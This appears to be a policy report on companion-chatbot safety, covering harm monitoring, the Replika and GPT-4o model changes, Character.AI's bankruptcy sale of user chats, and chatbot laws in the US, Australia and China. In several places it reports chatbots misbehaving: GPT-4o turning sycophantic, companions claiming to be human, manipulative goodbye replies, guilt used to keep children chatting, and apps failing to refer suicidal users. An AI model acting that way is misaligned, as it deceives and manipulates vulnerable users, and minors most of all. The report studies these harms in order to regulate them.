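The attorneys general also asked for recall procedures, according to a press release from the State of Connecticut. A chatbot provider doesn't have to retrieve a physical product, as a car maker does, and can switch off a feature for everyone within hours. If a fault could contribute to a death or exposes minors to sexual content, the provider should switch off the feature before it finishes investigating. It can wait until it understands the cause if the fault is only irritating.

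### Watching for harm without reading everything

All of this work would be easier if the provider kept every conversation and let staff read any of them, but users who confide in Sam would have good reason to object. Four methods reduce the intrusion, but each makes some harms harder to detect.

Aggregate statistics reveal the least about individuals. A weekly count of minors who chat after midnight contains no text, and it becomes risky only when a group is so small that the count describes one identifiable child. But a count doesn't show why use changed. If late-night use doubles, the provider won't know whether Sam is discouraging users from leaving or the school holidays have started.

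On-device checks run on the user's phone and send the provider only a result. The phone can add deliberate errors, reporting the truth three times in four and the opposite otherwise, so that no single report proves anything about its owner. Because the provider knows the error rate, it can still estimate the total. With 1,000,000 phones, the estimate would usually fall within about 1,700 users of the true figure. That margin is small enough to track 20,000 heavy users but too large to track 1,500 people with signs of suicidal planning. In an app like this one, on-device checks also protect less than they seem to, because Sam's model runs on a server and the text has to leave the phone anyway.

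Keeping chats for only a short time limits what a thief, a curious employee or a later owner of the company could read, but it also destroys evidence. The Raines allege that flags in their son's chats rose over about four months, and a company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost most of that trend. Keeping weekly counts of flags for longer than the chat text would preserve the trend.

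Human reviewers understand chats best but intrude most on privacy, so the provider should allow human review only on stated grounds. For the example app, those could be a flag above the higher threshold, a complaint from the user or their family, or an open investigation. Such reviews, along with weekly counts kept for a year and chats deleted after 30 days, would cover most urgent dangers. They would be less effective at detecting dependence on the app, so the provider could also ask adult volunteers to let researchers keep and study their chats for longer.

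Providers can test a live app without reducing users' privacy by having staff or software pose as users through test accounts. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots on several companion apps whether they were human, and characters on Character.AI and Nastia said yes. A provider could run the same check daily.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Withdrawing a feature can itself hurt people. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject". About half of Replika's users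 had a romantic relationship with their companion.

Some users described themselves as heartbroken or in crisis, and moderators of a Reddit community posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Replika's parent company, Luka, let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, with no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022. Posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The Reddit data alone can't establish that changing an app can damage mental health, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge, although *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this work as the first causal evidence of it. Upset users had more reason to post, and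 of 100 posts about serious mental health effects that the researchers read, only 34 explicitly described such struggles. Still, 32 of the 100 blamed the changes to Replika.

The same researchers asked 120 Replika users to rate how much they would mourn various losses, from 0 to 100. Losing the companion averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. These were committed users imagining a loss, so the scores are weak evidence of how people who open the app once a month would react.

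Replika had to act quickly to protect minors, but it didn't have to treat all adults alike. It could have switched off sexual content at once for anyone whose age it hadn't checked, and left it on for verified adults outside Italy while it decided what to do. Delivering the refusal in the companion's own voice made matters worse, because it felt like rejection by a partner. A plain notice from the company explaining what had changed and why would have made clear who had made the decision.

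### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI never sold GPT-4o as a companion, but many users reacted to its removal much as users of companion apps have. The company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after protests. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

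Some users saw their companion as inseparable from the model it ran on. One user in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) had cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. The sample includes only people who used a protest hashtag, and they posted about ten times each on average, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users the change hurt. The percentages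 also depend on classifications made by a language model, GPT-4o mini.

OpenAI had good safety reasons for moving people to a newer model. GPT-4o had become sycophantic in April 2025 and was the model Adam Raine had used, and OpenAI said GPT-5 produced less unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that is right, strong protests are partly a symptom of unhealthy reliance, and users' attachment to a risky model doesn't justify keeping it running.

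OpenAI could have ended GPT-4o's service with more care. The protesters' demands included reasonable notice, time to migrate and an adequate replacement. OpenAI could have closed the model to new users first, then run it alongside its replacement for two or three months so that people could carry over their instructions and get used to the new model. A longer overlap keeps people exposed to the older model's faults, so minors and anyone recently flagged as at risk should move first. Tone also matters. During the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy as a joke, which was insensitive to users who were about to grieve.

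Nobody appears to have tested how much notice helps. Users got no notice of the August removal and two weeks' notice of the February one, but the two removals differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

### Changing the model in the example app

A provider that uses a supplier's model may have no control over when the supplier retires it. The provider's contract should guarantee several months' notice so that it has time to repeat its safety tests and prepare its users.

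Software companies often limit the risk of an update by giving it to a few people first. If the example app gave a new model to 1% of its users, 10,000 people would have it, and about 15 of them would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Even if Sam mishandled 5% of those cases, the provider would probably see no more than one or two failures. A gradual release will reveal a colder tone or a jump in late-night use, but it includes too few crisis cases to test crisis replies, so those have to pass their tests before anyone gets the update.

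The provider should announce a model change in its own name and say what will feel different. For the first two weeks after the change, it should have extra reviewers on duty and keep the old model ready in case it has to switch back. It should take similar care with unplanned faults, since Namvarpour and colleagues point out that outages and forgotten details can feel like disruptions to a relationship. If a companion stops responding late at night, a young user should see a message that the service is down and a helpline that is still available.

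### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). At least seven families had sued it over suicides or other harm. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the app still had 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it.

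Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. The app, including its models and its users' chats, was a separate lot. On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for it, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. Harrison Dupré (2026) describes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* how the company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors.

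Later that month, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). The data for sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and it could resell the chats. Character.AI had told eSafety in 2025 that it had 37 trust and safety staff, but the buyer would have to hire only the company's top lawyer. According to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the states had set nine conditions for any buyer in October, and the company's standard sale contract contained none of them.

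The auction lot also included the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Companies create such scores to protect people, but a buyer could use them to identify vulnerable users. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide, and 21 million American accounts were for sale, so at least 9 million of those accounts must have been inactive or duplicates. The lot probably included chats from many people who had stopped using the app.

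The company's right to sell them is disputed. Its privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but also allowed a transfer if the company was sold. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July while looking for a buyer. Meanwhile, a chatbot on the app was telling users that it would share nothing without their explicit permission. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the court ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale.

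Smirks and Pangs won the auction, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts its bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai says that the app will keep running and that accounts, characters and chat histories will transfer to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai hopes to complete it by about 31 December.

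Excluding minors' accounts from the sale is an improvement on the opening terms, but it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. Chats by a 14-year-old who registered as an adult could still be sold. So could chats that a 19-year-old user wrote at 15, although the states wanted to exclude everything users had written as minors. The announcement includes no promise that the excluded minors' data will be deleted or that the buyer will not resell adults' chats.

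The models are a further problem because Character.AI trained them on users' conversations. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) points out that deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, and that personal details can sometimes be recovered from a model. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models built with data that its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models.

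One argument for letting the chats move is that an adult who has talked to the same character for two years may want to keep it. Deleting everything would also repeat the shock that Replika's users felt. But the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). Removing names wouldn't solve this, because months of detailed conversation can still identify a person. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in. That seems right, because it lets attached users keep their companion and protects people who have forgotten they had an account.

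### What a closure plan should settle in advance

A provider should write its closure plan before launch, because by the time a company files for bankruptcy, its creditors have a claim on anything valuable. The time to plan is also short: Character.AI's planned handover comes only 80 days after its filing. The provider should put its promises about data in its privacy policy, where they would carry much more weight than in a private plan. In Character.AI's case, the US Trustee wants the ombudsman to check the sale against standards that include the privacy policy.

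The example app's policy could say that an adult's chats will pass to a new owner only if that adult agrees, and that the provider will delete all other chats, including all minors' chats. The provider would never transfer risk scores or safety notes to anyone. Users would have time to download their conversations and a description of their companion. Chats relevant to a lawsuit need an exception, since deleting them could destroy a family's evidence. An independent custodian could hold those chats under the court's control.

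The provider also needs a record of which data it used to train each model, so that a court can identify the models trained on data the provider should not have used. If it never trains on minors' chats, fewer models will be affected. Any buyer should have to accept the existing privacy policy and to have age checks, crisis detection and trained reviewers working on the day it takes over.

The provider can't do any of this if it has run out of money, so while the business is healthy it could set aside three months' running costs, including reviewers' pay. It could take legal advice on how to keep creditors from claiming the fund. Once it decides to close, it should stop taking new users and renewing subscriptions, and tell existing users the final date.

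The company should tell the girl that the app is closing, early enough for her to save what she wants and tell someone she trusts. Sam, the chatbot, can then talk with her about the closure, without pleading or claiming to be afraid. Crisis detection should run until the last conversation, and the page that replaces the app should still show her a helpline.

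## Laws that prescribe particular safeguards

A design duty makes a safeguard compulsory, so a provider cannot legally drop it when money runs short. The duty has four parts: a defined product, a named safeguard, a trigger and a penalty. Under California's best-known duty, a companion chatbot (the product) must remind the user to take a break (the safeguard) after three hours of continuing chat with someone the provider knows is a minor (the trigger). If it doesn't, anyone injured by the failure can sue (the penalty).

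A flaw in any of the four parts can make the duty ineffective. The example app would not have to give the girl a reminder if Sam fell outside the definition, if the provider didn't know her age, or if she stopped chatting after two hours and fifty minutes.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what the product can do, whatever the company calls it, so it clearly includes Sam. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can't discuss mental health or other outside topics, and simple voice assistants.

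Some of the law's duties protect users of all ages. The provider must give a clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. If Sam's profile and replies make it obvious that Sam is AI, the provider may not have to give adults this notice. The provider must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

The provider's most important duty is to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The provider may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without one. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the provider must publish details of the protocol online.

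When a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, and must repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to prevent the chatbot from directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. These measures might not cover a written sexual role-play that contains no such images or instructions.

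From 1 July 2027, providers must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use, and the office will publish the data. Readers won't be able to tell from the referral totals which app looks after its users better. If the example app showed a helpline card after every flag, its 11,335 weekly flags would produce about 589,000 referrals a year, while the stricter detector would produce about 107,000. The higher total would include more people in danger, but also far more false alarms.

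Anyone who suffers an actual injury because of a violation of SB 243 can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. The law gives no public agency a specific power to enforce it.

### Adam's Law

California has already replaced SB 243's provisions on minors with SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The new law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

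Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a provider can no longer avoid its duties by not knowing a user's age. The provider must either determine age, mainly through signals from the operating system or app store, or give every user the children's protections. A child's account will by default have push notifications and memory between conversations turned off, and limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety, so the example app could still keep its short-lived safety notes.

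Providers must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children, including claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks and praising the child excessively. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, they must assess the risks to children and reasonably reduce them, which brings the law closer to a general duty of care.

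If the danger of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text says the provider can either notify a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher's statement that providers will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm leaves out the second option. If the provider knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The example app's plan to delete chats after 30 days would need an exception for those records. Companies would also find it harder to protect themselves from lawsuits by deleting evidence.

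Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a tenth of the example app's minors lived in California, one negligent violation affecting all of them could cost $50 million. Children and parents can also sue, but only for actual harm, and there is no $1,000 minimum as there is under SB 243. Independent audits become mandatory by 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Most companion app companies are probably well below that threshold.

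SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so the deletion would take effect on 1 January, as California laws normally do. Most of the new protections for children start on 1 July. Unless another provision fills the gap, companion apps will not have to give minors the three-hour reminder during those six months. The suicide protocol will still apply.

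### Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes

Australia's codes, which took effect for chatbots on 9 March 2026, are based on the material a service can produce. The technology industry drafted them under the Online Safety Act, and eSafety registered them and enforces them. According to eSafety's factsheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, the codes aim to protect children from pornography, high-impact violence, and instructions for self-harm, suicide or disordered eating.

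Duties are heavier where the risk is higher. The provider of a chatbot that can generate such material without appropriate safeguards must check users' ages. The provider of the example app could therefore block sexual role-play for everyone in Australia, or allow it for adults after an age check. Its plan to ask for proof of age when someone turns on romance probably fits the second option, as long as Sam can't produce explicit scenes before then. The provider can choose how to check ages, and the codes don't require government ID.

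This choice protects adults' privacy better than requiring every chatbot to verify every user, but it does little about harm that comes from a user's relationship with the chatbot. eSafety's factsheet lists no duty to refer a distressed user to a helpline, or to stop a companion from pleading with a 15-year-old to stay. A provider could remove all explicit material and still build an app that uses guilt to keep a child chatting past bedtime.

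Breaching a direction to comply carries a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million. eSafety says it will look for systemic failures, so one bad reply is unlikely to lead to a fine. Chatbots that can generate sexually explicit or other harmful material are among its first priorities for 2026.

It isn't clear how the duty of care that Parliament passed in November 2026 will affect the codes. Providers should keep complying with them unless the new act expressly replaces them.

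### New York, other states and China

New York has two laws on companion chatbots. Since 5 November 2025, the first, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has required protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts, as well as crisis referrals and regular notices that the user is talking to an AI (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). The governor signed the second on 28 October 2026 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives providers about nine weeks to prepare.

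The second law, Article 48, bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists these features, which include suggesting that the chatbot is alive or has human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, using flattery or emotional appeals, and encouraging secrecy. The attorney general can add features that simulate companionship to the list. A provider could still offer the girl a chatbot, but would have to remove nearly everything that makes Sam a companion.

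The list of banned features could also interfere with crisis care. It includes using information about a user's health, wellbeing or personal life from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago, and asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The law makes no exception for the example app's safety notes or Sam's follow-up question after a crisis, so both could be unlawful when the user is a minor. A provider could argue that a separate safety classifier isn't a companion feature, but it would be better for the attorney general to settle this in rules, which the law allows.

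Ten states joined California and New York in passing chatbot laws in 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026), lawyers who advise companies on AI, found that all twelve states' laws share the same basic structure. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) sets out how the laws in California, Oregon and Washington differ, and *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the reminder intervals in the other states. Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require AI notices every three hours for everyone. Connecticut and Georgia add hourly notices for minors. Hawaii requires reminders for minors every hour, and Idaho and Nebraska require them every three hours.

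China's five-agency Interim Measures date from 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). According to Just Security, they apply to services that simulate a person's personality and sustain emotional interaction, but exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) describes the limits on content for children.

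| Law | In force | Products it covers | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | AI companions | AI notices every three hours; suicide protocol and crisis referral |
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Services that simulate a person and sustain emotional interaction | No content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour, triggers extreme emotions or promotes harmful habits |
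| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship | AI notices every three hours, hourly for minors; crisis referral, including for eating disorders; no claims to be human |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Chatbots that simulate a relationship in three specified ways | Break reminders every three hours for minors; crisis referral and further help if the danger continues |
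| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Generative AI that gives continuing, adaptive responses | Twelve banned features for minors; age assurance |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Same as SB 243 | Time limits; memory and notifications off; crisis protocol; risk assessment |
| Eight other states | Signed in 2026 | Consumer chatbots, with varying definitions | AI notices or reminders every one to three hours, for everyone or for minors |

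A provider that serves the whole United States could follow the strictest state rule on notices, such as hourly notices for all minors. This approach does not work for memory, because a stored note that helps meet Oregon's duty to a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts might breach New York's twelve-hour limit on memory.

### The GUARD Act and other federal bills

The federal GUARD Act would bar minors from AI companions. It has not become law, and Gluck and Fryc did not include it in their August 2026 list of bills that had passed a chamber of Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

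Other federal bills have moved further. The House of Representatives approved a package of child safety measures on 29 June, but its future was unclear because the Senate's versions differed, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The KIDS Act, which has passed the House, would require AI notices every three hours. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

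### Products, ages and harms that the rules miss

A provider can escape Oregon's law by changing one feature. The law covers a chatbot only if it simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal conversation, and all three are required. ChatGPT remembers people and discusses their problems, but it may fall outside the law if it only answers what they ask. The example app's provider could try to escape the law by stopping Sam from asking unprompted emotional questions. That might reduce emotional dependence, but Oregon law would then not require the provider to maintain a suicide protocol.

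A definition that leaves out general-purpose chatbots is seriously flawed, since far more people confide in ChatGPT than in Character.AI. California's broader definition probably includes ChatGPT, and the legislature presumably thought so, since it named SB 1119 after a ChatGPT user. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that the scope of SB 243 remains uncertain for general-purpose products. Companies have an interest in keeping definitions narrow, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

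Broad definitions have drawbacks too. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of Article 48 would cover homework tutors, coding assistants and shopping tools. The final law exempts customer service, research and technical tools if they can't respond on topics outside their purpose. This test is sensible, because a shopping assistant that can't discuss loneliness won't become a user's confidant. The test may still be hard to pass, since many such tools run on general models that users can steer to other topics.

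The rules on age have a similar weakness. SB 243's duties to minors apply only when the provider knows that the user is a minor. If the girl enters a false date of birth, the provider owes her no break reminder, and a company that never estimates age will know about fewer minors than one that does. Oregon's law also applies when a provider has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, which should include a girl who keeps talking about her school. New York's Article 48 goes further by requiring providers to check age before offering any of the banned features. A user's own statement counts only if they say they are a minor. The drawback is that adults who want a companion will have to prove their age through checks that are sometimes wrong.

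A provider can also comply with a notice rule without making anyone safer. SB 243 requires reminders during "continuing" interactions, but Gluck points out that it doesn't specify how long a pause must be to restart the clock. Suppose the girl chats from seven until a quarter to ten, takes ten minutes to brush her teeth, and chats again until half past midnight. If that break restarts the clock, she sees no reminder in more than five hours with Sam. Even if she did see one, there is no good evidence that it would reduce her dependence.

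Crisis protocols have more potential to help, but a company can adopt one that works badly. In the Singapore tests, conducted months after SB 243 took effect, Replika and Character.AI rarely referred simulated users with a suicide plan to crisis help. This doesn't prove that either company broke the law, which protects only users in California, but the law had evidently not led the companies to make referrals reliable everywhere.

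### Clear rules and their enforcement

The best argument for design duties is that they are easy to understand. The example app's provider knows it must publish a suicide protocol without having to predict what a court will consider reasonable. This matters most for small companies. One with no trust and safety staff, such as Chub AI in 2025, would struggle to carry out a good risk assessment, but it could still add a helpline card. Even a duty that crude would have improved most of the companion apps that eSafety questioned.

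Outsiders can also check many of these duties easily. Tennessee bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, and a tester can ask a hundred chatbots about their qualifications in an afternoon. To check for a reminder required after three hours of use, a tester needs only one account and three hours. Judging whether a company took reasonable care is harder, because it often requires internal documents that only a court or regulator can demand.

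*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from an American technology think tank, supports targeted safeguards for documented harms, transparency and parental controls. It opposes blanket bans and age verification, and warns that differing state laws could burden companies without protecting children. The conflict over memory shows this concern is justified, but differences between state laws are a better argument for a common federal standard than for no crisis duty.

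Clear rules allow quick enforcement only if someone has the power and the motive to act. New York's attorney general can go to court when a provider is about to break Article 48, before any child is hurt, and seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a tenth of the example app's minors lived in New York, and Sam manipulated them when they said goodbye as often as the apps De Freitas and colleagues tested, Sam would send them 935 manipulative replies a week. If each reply counted as a violation, the maximum weekly penalty would be about $23 million. Under SB 243, an injured user has to find a lawyer and show that the violation caused the injury, which could take years.

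The Washington and Oregon laws and Article 48 start on 1 January 2027, so nobody can enforce them yet. The largest state action so far relies on general consumer protection laws rather than a companion chatbot law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI under those laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. In Australia, the prospect of enforcement may have influenced companies before any fine. Character.AI introduced age checks there and Chai ended free access at about the time the codes took effect, though eSafety's legal notices may also have prompted these changes.

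## The statutory duty of care in Australia, Canada and Britain

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, requires providers to look for foreseeable harms, reduce them and keep a written record that the regulator can inspect. This duty can cover chatbot behaviour that legislators did not think to ban. But the act still relies on lists of harms, and how it applies to a companion app depends heavily on what those lists contain.

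### From the September draft to the act

Australia's duty of care originated in an independent review of the country's Online Safety Act. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, the review advised that a service's obligations should increase with its reach and risk, including how likely children are to use it. The government responded to the review in April 2026 and explained its plans a month later in *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*. On 8 September it released a draft law, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*.

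The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 October with 23 amendments, one of them about chatbots. The conservative Coalition opposed it, so the Labor government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. On 24 November, the communications minister, Anika Wells, struck a deal with the Greens that added larger fines and a right for users to sue (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026). The Senate approved the bill the next day by 36 votes to 23, and the House by 97 to 43 (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026).

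| | September draft | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emotional intimacy with children | Not listed | Listed as harmful if it fosters dependence |
| Minister's power to add new harms | Yes | Removed |
| Material that services need not suppress | No list | Includes journalism, entertainment and harm reduction |
| Largest fine for a company | A$109 million | A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue |
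| Right to sue for a breach | None | For individuals and groups |
| Complaints | Handled by certain services | External complaints body as well |

The September draft shows how the parts of the duty fit together. Parliament changed some of its wording and most of its numbering, so details found only in the draft may differ in the act.

### Who is responsible, and for which AI services

Under the September draft, the duty applies to whoever provides an online service and to anyone able to control it day to day. The company behind the example app is therefore responsible for what Sam writes, even if it rents the model. The model's supplier probably isn't responsible, since it neither offers Sam to the public nor runs the app. A parent company that makes the daily decisions would be responsible too, and the wording might even cover a senior manager.

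The draft's list of services mentions AI only once, in an entry for services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another online service. That entry fits an image generator better than a companion, because the girl's conversations with Sam are private and she may never share them. But the list also includes "designated internet services", an existing legal category broad enough for most websites and apps, and almost certainly for Sam. The government clearly intends to cover chatbots, since its description of the act, reported by ABC News, names them alongside games and apps.

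Low-risk services fall outside the law. Wells gave the websites of a café and a bookkeeper as examples, according to Stan. The draft would also have let the minister exempt services that few Australians use. A small companion app might qualify for that exemption, but it is unlikely to count as low-risk if it holds intimate conversations with minors.

### What a safe online environment is

The duty's goal is a "safe online environment", which the September draft defines differently for adults and children. Everyone should be protected from "seriously harmful" material and conduct. Children should also be protected from a second list of material and conduct, and from harm associated with a service's design features. On social media, certain features may not operate at all for children under 16.

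The list for everyone includes sexual exploitation of children, grooming, threats of violence, support for terrorism, instructions for crimes, and anything that encourages people to consider suicide or harm themselves. The list for children adds pornography, encouragement of disordered eating, bullying, dangerous stunts, and hostile attitudes towards women. It also covers anything else that may cause a child serious harm.

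The revised draft kept that open category. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), an explainer from the Australia Institute think tank, reports that after a public backlash the government dropped the minister's power to extend both lists. Parliament would now have to amend the act to add a new harm to adults, but the open category may already cover a new harm to children.

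A harm can come from conduct that no user engaged in, at least under the draft. This matters for a chatbot, because Sam is part of the service and not one of its users. The lists cover the six hazards in the example app's risk assessment unevenly:

| Hazard | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of self-harm | Listed | Listed |
| Reinforced delusions | Not listed | Only if serious harm may result |
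| Emotional dependence | Not listed | Listed, with conditions |
| Sexual content involving minors | Listed | Listed, along with all pornography |
| Harmful advice | Only some kinds, such as instructions for self-harm or drug use | Also disordered eating and anything that may cause serious harm |
| Misuse of intimate data | Not listed | Only if serious harm may result |

Even the first row doesn't clearly cover a failure to refer the girl to help. If she says that nobody would notice her absence, Sam arguably encourages her to consider suicide by agreeing, but not by merely changing the subject, although she needed a direct question and a helpline. The lists describe harmful things a service might expose people to, and a missing referral isn't one of them. A regulator would have to argue that the provider needs crisis referral as a precaution against the listed harm. That is a good argument,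 because a chatbot that fails to recognise danger is also more likely to say something dangerous.

### The amendment on emotional intimacy

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed the October amendment on chatbots, and the government accepted it. The night before the vote, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call". According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which takes the wording from the Guardian, the amendment adds to the bill's list of harms chatbot behaviour that both "simulates emotional intimacy" and "encourages or fosters" a child's reliance on the chatbot instead of on other people.

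The amendment applies only if a chatbot simulates intimacy and also fosters dependence that takes the place of human relationships, though news reports often shorten this to a ban on emotional intimacy with children. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* points out that the amendment doesn't prohibit children from using chatbots. It doesn't seem to prohibit warmth either. If Sam remembers the girl's quarrel and asks whether she has messaged her best friend, it may sound intimate, but it encourages her to turn to a person.

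A reply such as "You don't need them, you've got me" would be easy to classify, because it simulates intimacy and encourages her to replace her friends. "I missed you so much" is harder. Sent once, it is a sentimental greeting, but as a lock-screen notification every afternoon it could foster the dependence that the amendment describes, so the provider would have to look at the pattern across weeks.

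A regulator would struggle to prove that a chatbot had replaced human relationships if it had to do so for each child. The longitudinal survey by Zhang and colleagues linked heavy companion use to less time with other people, but couldn't establish which came first. The words "encourages or fosters" help because a court could read "encourages" as a description of what the chatbot does. A reply telling a child to give up her friends would then count even if she ignored it. Reading the words to require that the child actually became dependent would delay enforcement until the harm had happened, which would defeat the purpose of a preventive duty.

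The amendment protects children, so the provider must have some idea of which users are children. Under the September draft, what a provider "ought reasonably to know" counts as well as what it knows. If a user talks to the app about year nine chemistry every evening, the provider could hardly defend itself by pointing to the adult date of birth on the account.

### How much a provider has to do

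No provider can promise that a language model will never write something harmful. The September draft dealt with this by requiring a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it listed the factors to weigh. The wording has since changed. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) quotes the duty as a requirement to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment".

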